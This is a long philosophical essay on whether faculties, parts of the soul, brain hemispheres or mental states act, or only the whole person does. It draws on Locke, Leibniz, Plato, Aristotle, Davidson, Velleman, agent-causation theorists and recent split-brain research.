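The name of a faculty can also refer to a mechanism that nobody has found yet. A physician of Locke's time who spoke of the digestive faculty may have meant whatever it is in the stomach that breaks down meat. If so, he was right that such a thing existed, and physiologists later found acid and enzymes. The word then refers to the vehicle of the power, which can act, as acid does when it dissolves meat. Many modern psychologists use "faculty" in this way. Locke's objection that abilities do not act does not apply to them, though they still have to explain how the mechanism works without turning it into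 a homunculus.

Locke's argument rules out only the ability itself as the thing that acts, and his restatement leaves open what does act. He wrote that digestion is the work of something able to digest, but that could be the stomach, its juices or the whole animal. Likewise, whatever understands must be able to understand, but that could be a man, a soul or a brain.

### In defence of common speech

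Locke thought it would be affected to give up the ordinary phrases about faculties altogether, and that even philosophers addressing the public should use "the ordinary fashion and language of the country", so far as truth and clarity allowed. He objected to people who went on to treat faculties as agents.

Leibniz used this concession to defend the question that Locke had called unintelligible. He agreed that, strictly speaking, only agents are free. But he suggested that when we ask whether a man's will is free, we are asking whether the man is free when he wills. Similarly, people who say that heat can melt wax mean only that a hot body can melt it.

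This is a good defence of the phrase, and it also identifies a question that Locke's preferred wording misses. Locke proposed asking whether the man is free. The man in the locked room is not free to leave, but we can still ask whether he was free when he chose to stay and talk. "Is his will free?" is a short way of asking that. Even "swift sleep" could have a similar sense if people used it to describe those who fall asleep quickly.

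The hymn writer Isaac Watts, in *Remarks on Mr. Locke's Essay*, made the same defence more bluntly. He granted that in strict philosophical speech it may be better to call the man or the soul free, rather than the will. But he held that philosophers should change ordinary ways of speaking only when they have to, and he saw no need to change this one, as long as someone explained that the soul's powers are not distinct beings. He also noticed that Locke had conceded the point, because after calling the question unintelligible, Locke said that people who dispute whether the will is free are really asking whether a man is free to will.

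Locke and his critics were therefore closer than they sound. They agreed about what is strictly true, and disagreed about how often the phrase misleads people. Locke only wrote that he suspected it had. We can check particular cases by trying to restate a sentence about a faculty as a sentence about the person who has it:

| Claim about a faculty | Claim about the person | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|
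| The singing faculty sings | Someone able to sing is singing | Yes, whenever anyone sings |
| The will directs the understanding | She chooses what to think about | Often |
| The understanding disobeys the will | She cannot stop thinking about something | Yes, for Locke's man on the rack, who cannot put aside the idea of pain |
| The will follows the understanding | She chooses what she judges to be best | Locke came to think that she often doesn't |
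| The will is free | She is free when she wills | Disputed |

All of these sentences still make sense when restated, and some become more interesting. Locke's opponents could say that they had meant the sentences in the second column all along. Leibniz also thought that the restatement should preserve the connection between thinking and choosing. Locke had granted that a thought may be the occasion of a choice, but Leibniz replied that the choice also depends on the thought. We can still say this after the restatement, since the woman's choices depend on what she thinks.

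A claim about a faculty can't be translated into a claim about the person if it goes beyond any fact about that person. If a philosopher says that the will has its own domain, where the understanding has no authority, we can ask what the person does differently as a result. If there is no answer, he has added another agent inside the person's mind without telling us anything about the person.

### Whether a person is free in willing

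Once the question is about the person, we can ask both whether she is free to avoid making a choice at all and whether she is free to choose either way.

Locke thought that when somebody proposes an action to a man, the man usually cannot avoid willing either to do it or not to do it. The action will either happen or not, and in both cases the outcome will be due to his will. Since freedom requires being able to do a thing or not do it, and he cannot avoid willing, he is not free to choose whether to will. Locke's example is a man out walking who is asked to stop. Whether he stops or goes on, he will have willed it.

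Leibniz denied that a person who does not do something must have willed not to do it. "I would have thought that one can suspend one's choice", he wrote, in the translation that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. He added that the judges of the Areopagus, the high court of ancient Athens, once could not decide a case and adjourned it for a hundred years. The accused went unpunished, though nobody had decided to acquit him. Similarly, if the woman with the job offer is still undecided when Friday passes and the firm withdraws its offer, she will have neither taken the job nor refused it.

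Locke had by then come close to granting this himself. From the second edition onwards, he held that people can usually suspend a desire while they examine whether satisfying it would be good for them. In the fifth edition, he limited his argument to actions proposed "as presently to be done". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the argument may fail even with this limit. Its example is a busy man in a chair who, when his children ask him to get up and make dinner, puts off deciding and so stays where he is without having willed to stay. The encyclopedia suggests that Locke may have had in mind only processes already under way, such as walking, which need a volition to keep them going. But people deep in conversation often keep walking without willing either to continue or to stop, so the argument is doubtful even for these processes.

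Watts objected instead that Locke's argument is a "mere fallacy" because it concerns whether a man can abstain from choosing altogether, while those who believe in free will care only whether he can choose or refuse a particular thing. Watts was right. Where the law makes everyone vote, a voter has to choose somebody, but it does not follow that she has to choose the candidate she does.

Locke had dealt only briefly with the question Watts preferred, whether a man is at liberty to will motion or rest, whichever he pleases. He thought the question absurd because it only asks whether a man is able to will the very thing he is already willing. Most commentators take him to mean that nobody is free to will one thing or another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends the minority view that Locke thought the answer was obviously yes. By his definition of freedom, a woman is free to will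 a walk if she can will it when she wills to will it, and can avoid willing it when she wills to avoid willing it. If willing to will a walk is just willing it, both conditions must hold, since she can do whatever she actually does.

On either reading, Locke did not give Watts what he wanted. A woman who asks whether she could have chosen differently is not asking whether she was able to make the choice she made. Leibniz thought there were better questions. One is how free her mind is, which is a matter of degree. A person in the grip of a violent passion cannot deliberate properly, so her mind is less free than that of someone who can rise above such passions. Another question is whether her reasons make her choice necessary. Leibniz answered that they incline her towards it, and even make it certain, without making any other choice impossible in itself. He saw no value in a freedom to will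 against everything that one's understanding presents, which he thought would put us below the animals.

### The regress of wills

Locke also argued that the demand for a free will leads to an endless series of wills. If a man's willing is free only when it depends on his will, it must depend on an earlier act of will, which must depend on another, and so on. Locke wrote that "wherever one stops, the actions of the last will cannot be free."

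Replacing "her will" with "she" does not remove this problem. If she can choose freely only by first choosing to choose, she needs endless choices, whether we credit them to her or to her will. The regress is therefore a separate argument from the one about powers, and it depends on two assumptions:

- Willing is free only if it depends on an earlier act of willing.
- The earlier act must be free as well.

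The second assumption conflicts with how Locke treated ordinary actions. He held that a woman walks freely if she can walk or stand still as she wills, and he did not require her willing to be free. By the same standard, her willing would be free if it depended on one earlier act of will, whether or not that act was free, and the series would stop there. The regress does apply to those who think an action is free only if the will behind it is free. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some scholastic philosophers held this view.

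People do sometimes shape what they will by an earlier choice. Leibniz observed that we attach ourselves to certain people and books and ignore whatever comes from the other side, and so in time change our own minds, usually without noticing. A woman who wants to want to study can join friends who study. Hobbes denied that a man can choose his future will, but he would have to admit that she can influence hers. He could still ask what caused her to want to change, and he thought that everything a person wills has causes that make it necessary.

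Those who believe in two-way powers will reject the first assumption. For them, a woman who chooses freely exercises a power that she could have exercised differently, without first choosing to choose. In the eighteenth century, Thomas Reid also held that agents have power over their wills. Locke's regress does not refute such views, but it does prevent their defenders from explaining free choice as another thing that people do by choosing to do it.

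### What determines the will

When Locke asked what determines the will, he first answered that the mind does. He wrote that a general power of directing is turned into a particular direction only by "the agent itself exercising the power it has that particular way". This answer stops the regress because it does not bring in a second will. But it is no more informative than saying that something able to digest has digested, because it identifies who chose without explaining why she chose as she did.

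Locke saw that people might want more, so he gave a second answer, about motives. In the first edition he had said that the prospect of the greater good determines the will. His friend William Molyneux objected that this made every sin a mistake of the understanding, and that it seemed harsh to damn a man because "he understands no better than he does". Locke changed his mind and held that some present uneasiness usually moves us, which is why a drunkard who sees that he is losing his health and his estate still goes to the tavern when he misses his companions.

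The drunkard deserves blame, on this later view, because he could have suspended his desire and thought about where it was taking him. Locke called this ability the source of all liberty, which is puzzling if liberty is only the power to act as one wills. A kleptomaniac who cannot resist the urge to steal a necklace still has that power, as long as he would leave the necklace alone if he willed to. Leisinger argues in *Liberty and Suspension in Locke's Essay* that Locke therefore required more than this for liberty. He cites Locke's statement that we would not be free if anything except our own judgement of good and evil determined what we willed. Most commentators disagree, and think that suspension is needed for something else, such as moral agency or the pursuit of happiness.

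If Leisinger is right, the second premise of Locke's argument is too simple, because freedom also requires the right connection between judging and willing. This would make Locke's conclusion more secure, since a free thing would have to judge as well as will and act, and a will does not judge.

Locke's first answer raises a difficulty for his own rule. He said that the mind determines the will, but he also wrote that "it is the man that does the action", and he treated the two claims as interchangeable. If a mind is a substance, it could at least be the agent. But if Hacker is right that having a mind is having a certain range of powers, then "the mind determines the will" ascribes an act to powers, just as "the will chooses" does. Locke would then have to apply his own correction and say that the man determines what he wills.

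## Whether inner conflict shows that parts of a person act

Replacing "her will chose" with "she chose" is easy when a woman knows what she wants but harder when she is torn. The woman with the job offer may want the salary but dread leaving her parents, and may say that part of her wants to go while another part is holding her back. If this is literally true, at least two things inside her are doing something, and neither is the whole woman.

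### Plato's argument

The best-known argument for taking such talk literally comes from Plato's *Republic*, a dialogue from the fourth century BC. Its main speaker, Socrates, at first finds the phrase "master of himself" absurd, because anyone who is his own master must also be his own servant. He suggests that people use the phrase when the better part of a man's soul controls the worse part. He then asks whether we learn with one part of ourselves, get angry with another and desire food and drink with a third, or do each with the whole soul.

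His argument for separate parts has four steps:

1. One thing cannot do or undergo opposites at the same time, in the same respect and in relation to the same thing.
2. Wanting something and refusing it are opposites, like pulling it towards you and pushing it away.
3. People are sometimes thirsty and yet refuse to drink.
4. So whatever in the soul urges them to drink is different from whatever forbids it.

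Socrates knows that the rule about opposites has apparent exceptions. A top spinning on one spot seems to stand still and move at the same time. He answers that it stands still with respect to its axis and moves with respect to its circumference. He also thinks it wrong to say that an archer's hands push the bow away and draw it closer at the same time, because one hand pushes and the other pulls. Rather than try to deal with every possible exception, he treats the rule as a hypothesis and agrees to give up whatever depends on it if it turns out to be false.

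Socrates has so far separated reason, which forbids the drink, from appetite, which wants it. He adds a third part, spirit, with the story of Leontius, who noticed some corpses at the place of execution. Leontius wanted to look and was disgusted with himself. He covered his head for a while, but then ran up to the bodies and told his eyes, "take your fill of the fine spectacle". Socrates concludes that anger can fight appetite and so is not a kind of appetite. It is not a kind of reasoning either, since small children are full of anger long before they can reason.

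### One man with two desires

The qualifications in the rule about opposites make it hard to deny, but they also limit what it can prove. Paul Shorey, who translated the dialogue in the 1930s, notes that "in the same respect" means in the same part or aspect. A top's axis is only an aspect of the top, and it doesn't do anything. If the thirsty man is like the top, he is drawn to the water in one respect and averse to it in another, but he is still one man. The archer does have parts that do different things, but a single archer pushes with one hand and pulls with the other.

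It is also doubtful that the thirsty man does opposite things. The opposite of wanting to drink is lacking that desire, and nobody both has and lacks it. He wants to drink and also wants not to drink, as a shopper may want a coat and want to keep the money it costs. Plato describes desire as the soul's pull on its object, but one thing can be pulled in two directions, as a single boat can be by ropes from both banks of a river.

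Socrates insists that thirst is a desire simply for drink, not for good drink. He needs this claim because otherwise a man who learned that the water was bad for him would stop being thirsty instead of resisting his thirst. But the claim makes it easier to say that the thirst and the refusal concern the water in different respects. A patient waiting for an operation may want water because it is wet and refuse it because his surgeon has told him not to drink.

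The argument from inner conflict gives good evidence that people have different sources of motivation. Shorey mentions Sir Philip Sidney, who passed his cup to a wounded comrade, and says that whatever made him do so differed from the animal instinct it overcame. Accepting this doesn't require any particular view of the soul. People can be thirsty without reasoning about it, and can reason about water without being thirsty, so thirst and reason are distinct powers by Ockham's test. But it takes a further argument to show that these powers are distinct agents.

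If the parts were agents, inner conflict would be harder to understand. Two neighbours can disagree about a fence without either of them being torn. A thirsty man who refuses to drink is torn only if the thirst and the refusal both belong to him. Plato often writes as though they do. He asks what *we* do with each part, and he describes a man who gives in to his desires as angry with himself. Descartes went further and denied that the soul had a lower part. He thought that what people called a fight between two parts of the soul was really a struggle between the soul and the body.

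### Aristotle on cutting up the soul

In *De Anima*, Aristotle advised people to say that a man thinks with his soul, and he later asked how many parts a soul could have. He thought that those who divided it into calculating, passionate and desiring parts had no good reason to stop at three, because the powers to take in food, to perceive and to imagine differ from one another more than passion differs from desire. He wrote that "in a sense there is an infinity of parts".

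This is not quite fair to Plato, because he was looking for motives that can conflict, and the power to digest a meal does not conflict with anyone's judgement. But Plato's own test also produces too many parts. Someone who is hungry and sleepy may want both to cook and to stay in bed. Both desires belong to appetite, so by the same reasoning appetite would have to split in two. Reason would also have to split in a judge who sees a strong case on each side.

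Aristotle had a better objection. He argued that dividing the soul this way splits up appetite, by which he meant wanting of every kind. Wishing would belong to the calculating part, and passion and desire to the unreasoning parts, so a soul with three parts would have appetite in each. He called this absurd. For reason to hold the thirsty man back, he must want something that his reasoning recommends, such as surviving the operation. The conflict is then between two things he wants, rather than between wanting and something else.

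Aristotle reached a similar conclusion by asking what makes animals move. Thought alone doesn't, because people sometimes see that they should avoid something and pursue it anyway. Craving alone doesn't either, because people with self-control have cravings and do not act on them. He concluded that a single faculty, appetite in the broad sense, starts movement, though one animal can have many appetites. These appetites can oppose each other only in creatures with a sense of time. Through thought, we see reason to hold back because of what will happen later, while a pleasure close at hand seems simply good. This explains the conflict by what one creature can take into account, without assuming a second creature inside it. Aristotle still sometimes pictured one appetite pushing another, as one sphere sets another moving, but he held that the animal moves itself because it is capable of appetite.

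### Combat and constitution

If two desires belong to one woman, we still need to know what she does when they conflict. Korsgaard (2008) compares two models in *Self-Constitution in the Ethics of Plato and Kant*. In the combat model, which she attributes to David Hume, reason and passion are independent sources of motivation that struggle for control. In the constitutional model, which she finds in Plato and Kant, they have different jobs. Appetite makes a proposal, reason decides whether to act on it, and spirit carries out the decision. An action belongs to the person because it comes from her constitution, and therefore from her as a whole, rather than from a force at work in her.

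Suppose the woman refuses the job. In the combat model, her dread was stronger than her ambition, as one team in a tug of war may be stronger than the other, and it is hard to see what she contributed. In the constitutional model, the dread suggested a course of action and she decided whether to take it. This is closer to how people deliberate, since they can ask whether a strong feeling is a good reason. (Harry Frankfurt's idea that a person may identify with one of her desires is another attempt to find her a place in the struggle.)

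The comparison with a state risks bringing back an inner agent. The rulers of Plato's city are people who make decisions, so if we take the comparison literally, reason becomes an official inside the woman. Korsgaard avoids this only if "reason decides" is short for "she decides by reasoning".

The case of Leontius is also a difficulty. He looked at the corpses against his better judgement, so his constitution failed, but he was the one who ran up and looked, and he blamed himself for it. Korsgaard also ties an action's goodness to whether it unifies the person who chooses it, so she can call what Leontius did a defective action. That seems right, but it means a person can act without being fully unified.

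### Davidson's divided mind

Cases like that of Leontius led the American philosopher Donald Davidson to divide the mind for a different reason. In *Paradoxes of Irrationality* (1982, reprinted in a 2004 collection), he called irrationality "a failure within the house of reason". A stone isn't irrational, because it has no reasons to get wrong. Amen quotes the resulting paradox in *Davidson on Irrationality and Division*. If we explain an irrational act too well, we make it look rational, but if we just call the person incoherent, we lose the otherwise coherent thinking that made the act look irrational.

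In Davidson's example, a man stumbles on a branch in a park and, thinking it dangerous, throws it into a hedge. On his way home he realises that it may now stick out and endanger someone else. He judges that, all things considered, going back is not worth the trouble, but he goes back. Philosophers call this akrasia, or weakness of will. The man meets the definition quoted in *On Two Solutions to Akrasia* because he acts intentionally while believing that he could do something else and judging that the alternative would be better.

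Davidson thought that a mind can be in conflict without being divided. According to Amen, he held that "going back would make the path safer" and "going back would waste an hour" each support an action only in light of certain reasons, so one person can accept both without contradicting himself. On this view, we can explain the thirsty man who refuses to drink without dividing his mind into parts. The man in the park is harder to explain because he ignores his own principle that he should do what he judges best overall. His wish to move the branch is a reason to go back, and it causes him to ignore the principle, but it isn't a reason to ignore it.

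Mental causes that are not reasons are common between two people. In another of Davidson's examples, I grow a beautiful flower because I want you to come into my garden, and you come in to see it. My desire caused your visit, but it was not your reason for coming. Davidson proposed that something similar can happen within one person if his mind has partly independent divisions. The beliefs and desires in each division make sense together, and a state in one can affect a state in another without being a reason for it. In her introduction to Davidson's *Problems of Rationality* (2004), Marcia Cavell adds that a person may accept each of two contradictory propositions separately without accepting the contradiction, as long as something keeps them apart.

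These divisions are groupings of attitudes, and Davidson denied that they have to be agents. *Does Freudian Theory Resolve “The Paradoxes of Irrationality”?* quotes his remark that the idea is "not one that demands a little agent in the division". It also asks why he said earlier in the same essay that parts of the mind are "in important respects like people". He meant that the beliefs and desires in a division can combine to cause things, as they do when someone acts intentionally. If an agent is just something whose beliefs and desires cause what it does, then the divisions would seem to be agents. Davidson can avoid this result if the man in the park is the one who goes back, and the division only helps to explain why.

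The philosopher John Heil doubted that we need the divisions and suggested that a desire may simply move us more than we think it should. Amen replies that this describes weakness of will without explaining how a man can contradict a principle he accepts. But the contradiction depends on Davidson's view that to intend something is to judge, without qualification, that it is good. If we reject that view, a man can sincerely accept a principle and still fail to follow it, as people who believe in punctuality are sometimes late. Heil's simpler account then seems good enough for the man in the park, though a person who deceives himself may still have to keep two beliefs apart.

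### Patients with divided brains

Leontius knew about both of his desires, but some neurological patients seem to lack even this much unity. Surgeons have cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of nerve fibres that connects the brain's two hemispheres, to stop severe epileptic seizures from spreading. According to the University of Amsterdam's *Split brain does not lead to split consciousness* (2017), Roger Sperry and Michael Gazzaniga made these "split-brain" patients famous.

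Their experiments relied on how the brain is wired. The right hemisphere receives whatever appears to the left of the point a person is looking at, and it controls the left hand. The left hemisphere deals with the right side and, in most people, also controls speech. The experimenters showed a picture on one side only, or put an object in one hand, and asked the patient to name it or pick it out. *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020), a joint review by researchers who disagree about the results, reports that patients could name things on the right but said they had seen nothing when something appeared on the left, even though they could pick out the correct object with the left hand. A patient known as Joe saw the word "Texas" on his left and drew a cowboy hat with his left hand, but could not say why.

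Joe also learned to play a guessing game with himself. When a number appeared on his left, he guessed aloud, and his left hand pointed up or down until he said the right number. De Haan and colleagues point out that he may have known the number all along and had trouble finding the word, even though the game looks like cooperation between two people. Outside the laboratory, most split-brain patients behave normally and say they feel unchanged.

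Pinto, Neville and colleagues (2017), in *Split brain*, tested two patients whose scans confirmed that the whole corpus callosum was cut. As earlier studies would predict, neither could compare things on the left with things on the right. But both could tell when something had appeared anywhere in view, and they reported its location, orientation and identity far better than chance. It made no difference whether they answered with the left hand, the right hand or in words, even when they were very confident. Pinto, de Haan and Lamme (2017), in *The Split-Brain phenomenon revisited*, concluded that a split brain produces one conscious agent with two separate streams of perception.

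*Unifying control over the body* (Volz, Hillyard and colleagues, 2018) replied that two conscious streams could produce the same results. One hemisphere might cue the other through tiny movements of the eyes or face. An earlier patient, LB, could name numbers on his left, but he took longer to name larger ones and admitted to counting silently until one "stood out". Pinto and colleagues did not report reaction times for their experiments with spoken answers, so a similar delay might have gone unnoticed. Each hemisphere can also guide either hand in simple tasks. When the word "hot" was shown to one hemisphere of a patient and "dog" to the other, his left hand drew a fire and then a dog on top of it, but never a hot dog.

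Two newer patient studies suggest different conclusions. *Visual integration across fixation* (2023) tested DDC, one of the two patients in the 2017 study. He was very poor at matching things across the two sides, though he was confident that he was doing well. He could combine information from both sides when the task forced him to work deliberately, one step at a time. *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) tested four other patients. Surgeons had cut the whole corpus callosum in three of them, and all but about a centimetre at the back in the fourth, BT. The table gives the number of correct answers.

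| Task | BT | NR | TJ | LJ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say how many fingers appear on the right | 4 of 4 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 3 | Not tested |
| Say how many fingers appear on the left | 4 of 4 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 3 | Not tested |
| Show where a touch was, using the same hand | 10 of 10 | 7 of 8 | 26 of 26 | 3 of 4 |
| Show where a touch was, using the other hand | 10 of 10 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 30 | 0 of 3 |
| Name an object in the right hand | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 6 of 6 | 4 of 5 |
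| Name an object in the left hand | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 5 |

TJ said she felt nothing in her left hand, although she could use that hand to show exactly where someone had touched it. When she could not arrange coloured blocks with her right hand, she said something was wrong with her vision, and then arranged most of them correctly with her left. Bekir and colleagues found no sign of the unified control that Pinto and colleagues had reported.

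Many of these counts are very small, but the pattern across patients is clear. It may not contradict the 2017 results. The three patients with complete cuts had their surgery less than three years before the tests, while Discover reports that both patients in the 2017 study had theirs decades earlier, which gave those two much longer to learn cues or develop other connections. BT's results also make it harder to count agents by looking at anatomy, because if a complete cut produces two choosers and BT is only one, the difference depends on a centimetre of fibres.

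### What would show two choosers

The tests so far mostly measure whether information gets from one hemisphere to the other. This does not settle who is choosing, because one person can fail to connect two things she knows, and two people can share everything they know. *Hemispheric disparity theory* holds that each hemisphere has what it needs to generate consciousness, but even if a person had two streams of consciousness, there would not necessarily be two agents making choices.

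de Haan and colleagues propose a more direct test. A patient would choose freely among four options and indicate the choice by imagining something, while a scanner read the answer from each hemisphere separately. If the hemispheres chose independently and had no favourites, they would agree about a quarter of the time. Consistent agreement would suggest a single decision, though two choosers with the same upbringing and tastes might also agree often. Disagreement would be more striking, but it could come from one person who wavers, or from processes that aren't choices at all. A hand that moves outside a patient's control, as sometimes happens soon after surgery, is not evidence that the hand or its hemisphere has decided anything.

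Better evidence would show each hemisphere responding to reasons. Suppose a patient is choosing between two bicycles, and experimenters show one hemisphere the prices and the other the damaged brakes. If the patient failed to combine the two facts, that would not be enough to show two choosers, because Pinto, de Haan and Lamme expect the same from one agent with divided perception. But if each hemisphere consistently chose a different bicycle, changed its choice when it alone learned something relevant, and tried to get round the other's choice, it would be hard to say that there was only one chooser. Experimenters would also need to record eye and muscle movements, as Volz and colleagues recommend. If the hemispheres stopped cooperating whenever they could not exchange outward cues, that would favour two choosers. If they cooperated through the remaining nerves, that would be weaker evidence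 of two choosers, since an ordinary person's hemispheres also depend on nerves to work together.

The number of agents in one patient may not be a whole number. de Haan and colleagues take seriously the possibility that two agents in a patient share some experiences and decisions but not others. If there were clearly two, they would be like Aquinas's two men who share one eye, except that they would share nearly a whole body. We would then have found two agents where we expected one, and it would not follow that parts of an undivided person choose. The patient waiting for his operation can tell the nurse both that he is thirsty and why he won't drink, and can ask her to take the glass away because he doesn't trust himself with it.

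## Whether the agent acts or only its desires and intentions do

If the patient's desire to survive his operation outweighed his thirst and caused him to refuse water, it is not obvious what was left for the patient himself to do.

The difficulty comes from the most widely held theory of action, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* calls the standard theory. On this theory, behaviour is intentional when the agent's mental states and events cause it.

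### Reasons as causes

The modern version of the theory comes from "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), the first essay in Davidson's *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, many philosophers were convinced at the time that reasons could not be causes. They thought that even "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" did not give a cause of his kneeling.

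Davidson held that anyone who acts for a reason has a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind and believes that what they are doing is of that kind. The attitude may be a lifelong love of children, a sense of duty or a sudden urge. He called the attitude and the belief together the agent's "primary reason" for the action, and claimed that this reason is its cause.

Davidson's main argument concerns the word "because". Suppose a man wants to lose weight and believes that exercise will help, but exercises only to see his friends at the gym. Davidson thought that causation accounts for the difference between having a reason to act and acting for that reason, and that nobody had offered a satisfactory alternative.

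Critics replied that causes require laws, and that no law connects wanting to lose weight with going to the gym. Davidson asked them to imagine a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's newspaper and a catastrophe reported on page 13 of a different newspaper on Wednesday. The hurricane may have caused the catastrophe, though no law connects events reported on those pages. A law only has to cover the two events under some description, which for reasons and actions might be neurological or chemical.

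The theory must also require that the reason cause the action in the right way. Davidson later described a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope and knows that loosening his hold would do it. This desire and belief unnerve him so much that they cause his grip to loosen, but he does not let go of the rope intentionally. In 1963 Davidson had hoped that somebody would state conditions that exclude such cases, but ten years later he concluded that nobody could do so without using the notion of intention.

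### The agent as a place where things happen

A. I. Melden, one of the philosophers Davidson was answering, thought that if desires caused our conduct, each of us would be "a helpless victim of all that occurs in and to him". Davidson traced this worry to the assumption that every cause has an agent. If I caused my action, it seems I must have done so by an earlier action, which I must also have caused, and so on without end. If I did not cause it, I seem to be a victim. Davidson replied that "some causes have no agents". These causes include the states and changes in a person that make an event a free and intentional action because they are the person's reasons for it as well as its causes.

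This is a good answer to Melden, since a man's wish to survive does not overpower him from outside. David Velleman agreed that reasons cause actions, but he thought the standard theory left something out. In "What Happens When Someone Acts?" (1992), he complained that in that theory psychological events take place in a person and his body then moves, while the person himself is only the place where this happens. Speaks (2004), in *Velleman’s self-referential theory of action*, summarises the complaint as the claim that in the clearest cases of intentional action, the cause should be the agent and not a belief and a desire inside the agent.

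In Velleman's example, a man meets a friend to settle a minor disagreement, but his remarks grow sharper and they part in anger. He later realises that old grievances had led him, without his noticing, to resolve to end the friendship, and that this resolution had made his remarks sharper. His desires produced an intention, which produced his behaviour, as the standard theory requires. Yet he may feel that he played no part in ending the friendship.

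The example shows that desires and intentions can produce behaviour without the kind of involvement we expect from a person making up his mind. The man still did something, since he spoke sharply and his friend can fairly blame him for it.

Jennifer Hornsby thinks we should abandon the standard theory instead of adding to it. Her *Agency and Alienation* quotes Velleman's problem "of finding an agent at work amid the workings of the mind" and rejects the search, because an agent's place is in the world she inhabits. In a later paper, Hornsby grants that a woman's states of mind may help explain why her arm moved, but says this leaves out her part in bringing about what she intended. Hornsby is right that nobody should expect to find a person among their mental states, but we still need to know how the man in the quarrel differs from a man who decides to end a friendship.

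### Identifying with a desire

One proposal is that only some of an agent's desires represent the agent. In "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), Harry Frankfurt described a drug addict who hates his addiction. The addict wants both to take the drug and not to take it, and he wants the second desire to move him. Frankfurt said that the addict identifies himself with the desire to abstain. When the craving is stronger, a force that is not his own moves him to take the drug.

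Gary Watson objected that a desire about desires is only another desire, so it is unclear why it should represent what the addict himself wants if his craving does not. If it needs the support of a third desire, the third will need a fourth. Frankfurt later suggested that a person can end this series by committing himself decisively to a desire. But committing oneself is something a person does, so this explains a person's acting by appealing to another of his acts. Frankfurt also suggested that the person is simply satisfied with the desire. This avoids the circle, but Michael Bratman pointed out that people may be satisfied with a desire because they are too exhausted or depressed to question it.

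Frankfurt's idea works better as an account of which desires a person endorses than of who acts. However much the addict hates his craving, he is the one who finds a dealer, pays him and takes the drug.

### A motive that plays the agent's part

Velleman looked for a mental state that does what we expect an agent to do and that an agent cannot disown. He thought that when people deliberate, they consider their motives and support the ones that give them the best reasons. He proposed that the desire to act in accordance with reasons plays this role. It adds its force to whichever motives seem to provide the strongest reasons, so they can prevail even if they would have been too weak alone. The woman with the job offer can question her ambition or her dread of moving, but if she asks whether she should care about reasons at all, she is already looking for a reason and so is still moved by that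 desire.

Velleman called this motive a part of the agent that produces behaviour in her name. Locke's argument does not refute him, even though the motive sounds like the faculties Locke ridiculed, because Locke allowed that states of mind can be causes. The motive can help produce an action while the agent is the one who acts, just as stomach acid dissolves meat while the person is the one who eats and digests dinner.

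Whether Velleman repeats the old mistake depends on what the motive is supposed to do. If it compares reasons and favors some over others, it must understand them, which makes it a homunculus. If it only adds force to the motives that the woman judges to be best supported, there is no second agent. But then the motive does not explain her judging, which seemed to be the most important part of her contribution.

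The account also covers only some actions. Leontius ran up to the corpses against his better judgement, and a dog can bury a bone without wanting to act in accordance with reasons. Velleman was concerned with full-blooded human action and could classify these cases as lesser kinds of activity. But people also speak of cleaning agents, as Alvarez and John Hyman note in *Agents and Their Actions*. So the desire to act in accordance with reasons may make some actions especially our own, but it can't be what makes something an agent.

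### Agents as causes

Other philosophers conclude that no mental state can do what the agent does, and that agents themselves cause things, a view called agent causation. According to Buckareff's *Two-Way Powers as Derivative Powers*, Thomas Reid thought of an active power as a quality that makes a cause able to bring about its effect. For Reid, the cause is the agent who has this quality, and the quality itself causes nothing.

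Roderick Chisholm revived the idea in 1964, using Aristotle's example of a man who moves a stone by moving a staff with his hand. The staff's movement causes the stone's movement, and events in the man's muscles and nerves cause his hand to move. But Chisholm held that at some point the man himself causes an event, probably in his brain, and that no earlier event causes him to do so.

Davidson asked in "Agency" (1971) what this adds. If causing the brain event is a further action, the man needs another action to cause that one. If it isn't, "the man caused it" seems to mean only that he did it. Chisholm could accept the second alternative, because he thought that nothing simpler could explain agent causation. But then his answer, like Locke's claim that the mind determines the will, identifies who chose but doesn't explain why.

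C. D. Broad raised a different objection in the 1930s. An event happens at a particular time, and we usually explain the timing by something that changed just beforehand. A match lights when somebody strikes it. The woman who refuses the job at noon on Thursday has existed for years, so her existence cannot explain why she refuses at noon. If we explain the timing by something that happens to her at noon, such as a sudden memory of her parents' kitchen, that event looks like the cause, and we no longer need to say that she is.

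Timothy O'Connor's version of agent causation gives reasons a larger role. As Buckareff describes it, a person's reasons shape her tendency to cause one outcome or another, giving each outcome a probability between zero and one. If the woman's dread made her four times as likely to refuse as to accept, it helps explain her refusal. The tendency also helps explain the timing, since she could not have had it before the offer arrived. But if the tendency stayed the same from Monday to Friday, it doesn't explain why she refused on Thursday.

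Perhaps nothing explains why an agent acts at one moment rather than another. In her defence of two-way powers, Steward discusses radium, which seems to emit particles at moments that nothing determines. If that is right, Broad was wrong to assume that every event's timing has an explanation. But defenders of agent causation do not want a refusal to be like the decay of an atom. Broad's objection therefore leaves agent causation possible, though it shows that agent causation explains less about our choices than we might have hoped.

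### Leibniz's balance

Agent causation and the standard theory can both make the agent seem separate from her motives. Leibniz rejected this separation in 1716, while corresponding with Samuel Clarke, an English clergyman who defended Newton's views. Leibniz had compared motives to weights on a balance, and Clarke objected that a balance is passive, whereas intelligent beings are active.

Leibniz replied in *Mr. Leibnitz's Fifth Paper* that the mind acts by virtue of its motives, "which are its Dispositions to act". Strictly speaking, he said, motives "do not act upon the Mind, as Weights do upon a Balance". Clarke thought a mind could prefer a weak motive to a strong one. Leibniz answered that this separates the mind from its motives, as though it had other dispositions with which to accept or reject them. But Leibniz counted every disposition to act voluntarily as a motive, whether it comes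 from reasons, passions or earlier impressions.

This is the best reply to the complaint that the agent is only a place where things happen. The woman's dread is one of the ways she is disposed to act. When she refuses out of dread, she refuses by virtue of it, much as Aquinas's fire heats by its heat, rather than looking on while the dread pushes her into refusing.

Frankfurt's addict poses a problem for this reply. He feels that his craving is not really his, but on Leibniz's view it is as much one of his dispositions as his wish to abstain. Leibniz also continued to think that motives have an effect like that of weights and that every mind follows its strongest inclination, so treating the mind as active did not make its choices any less predictable.

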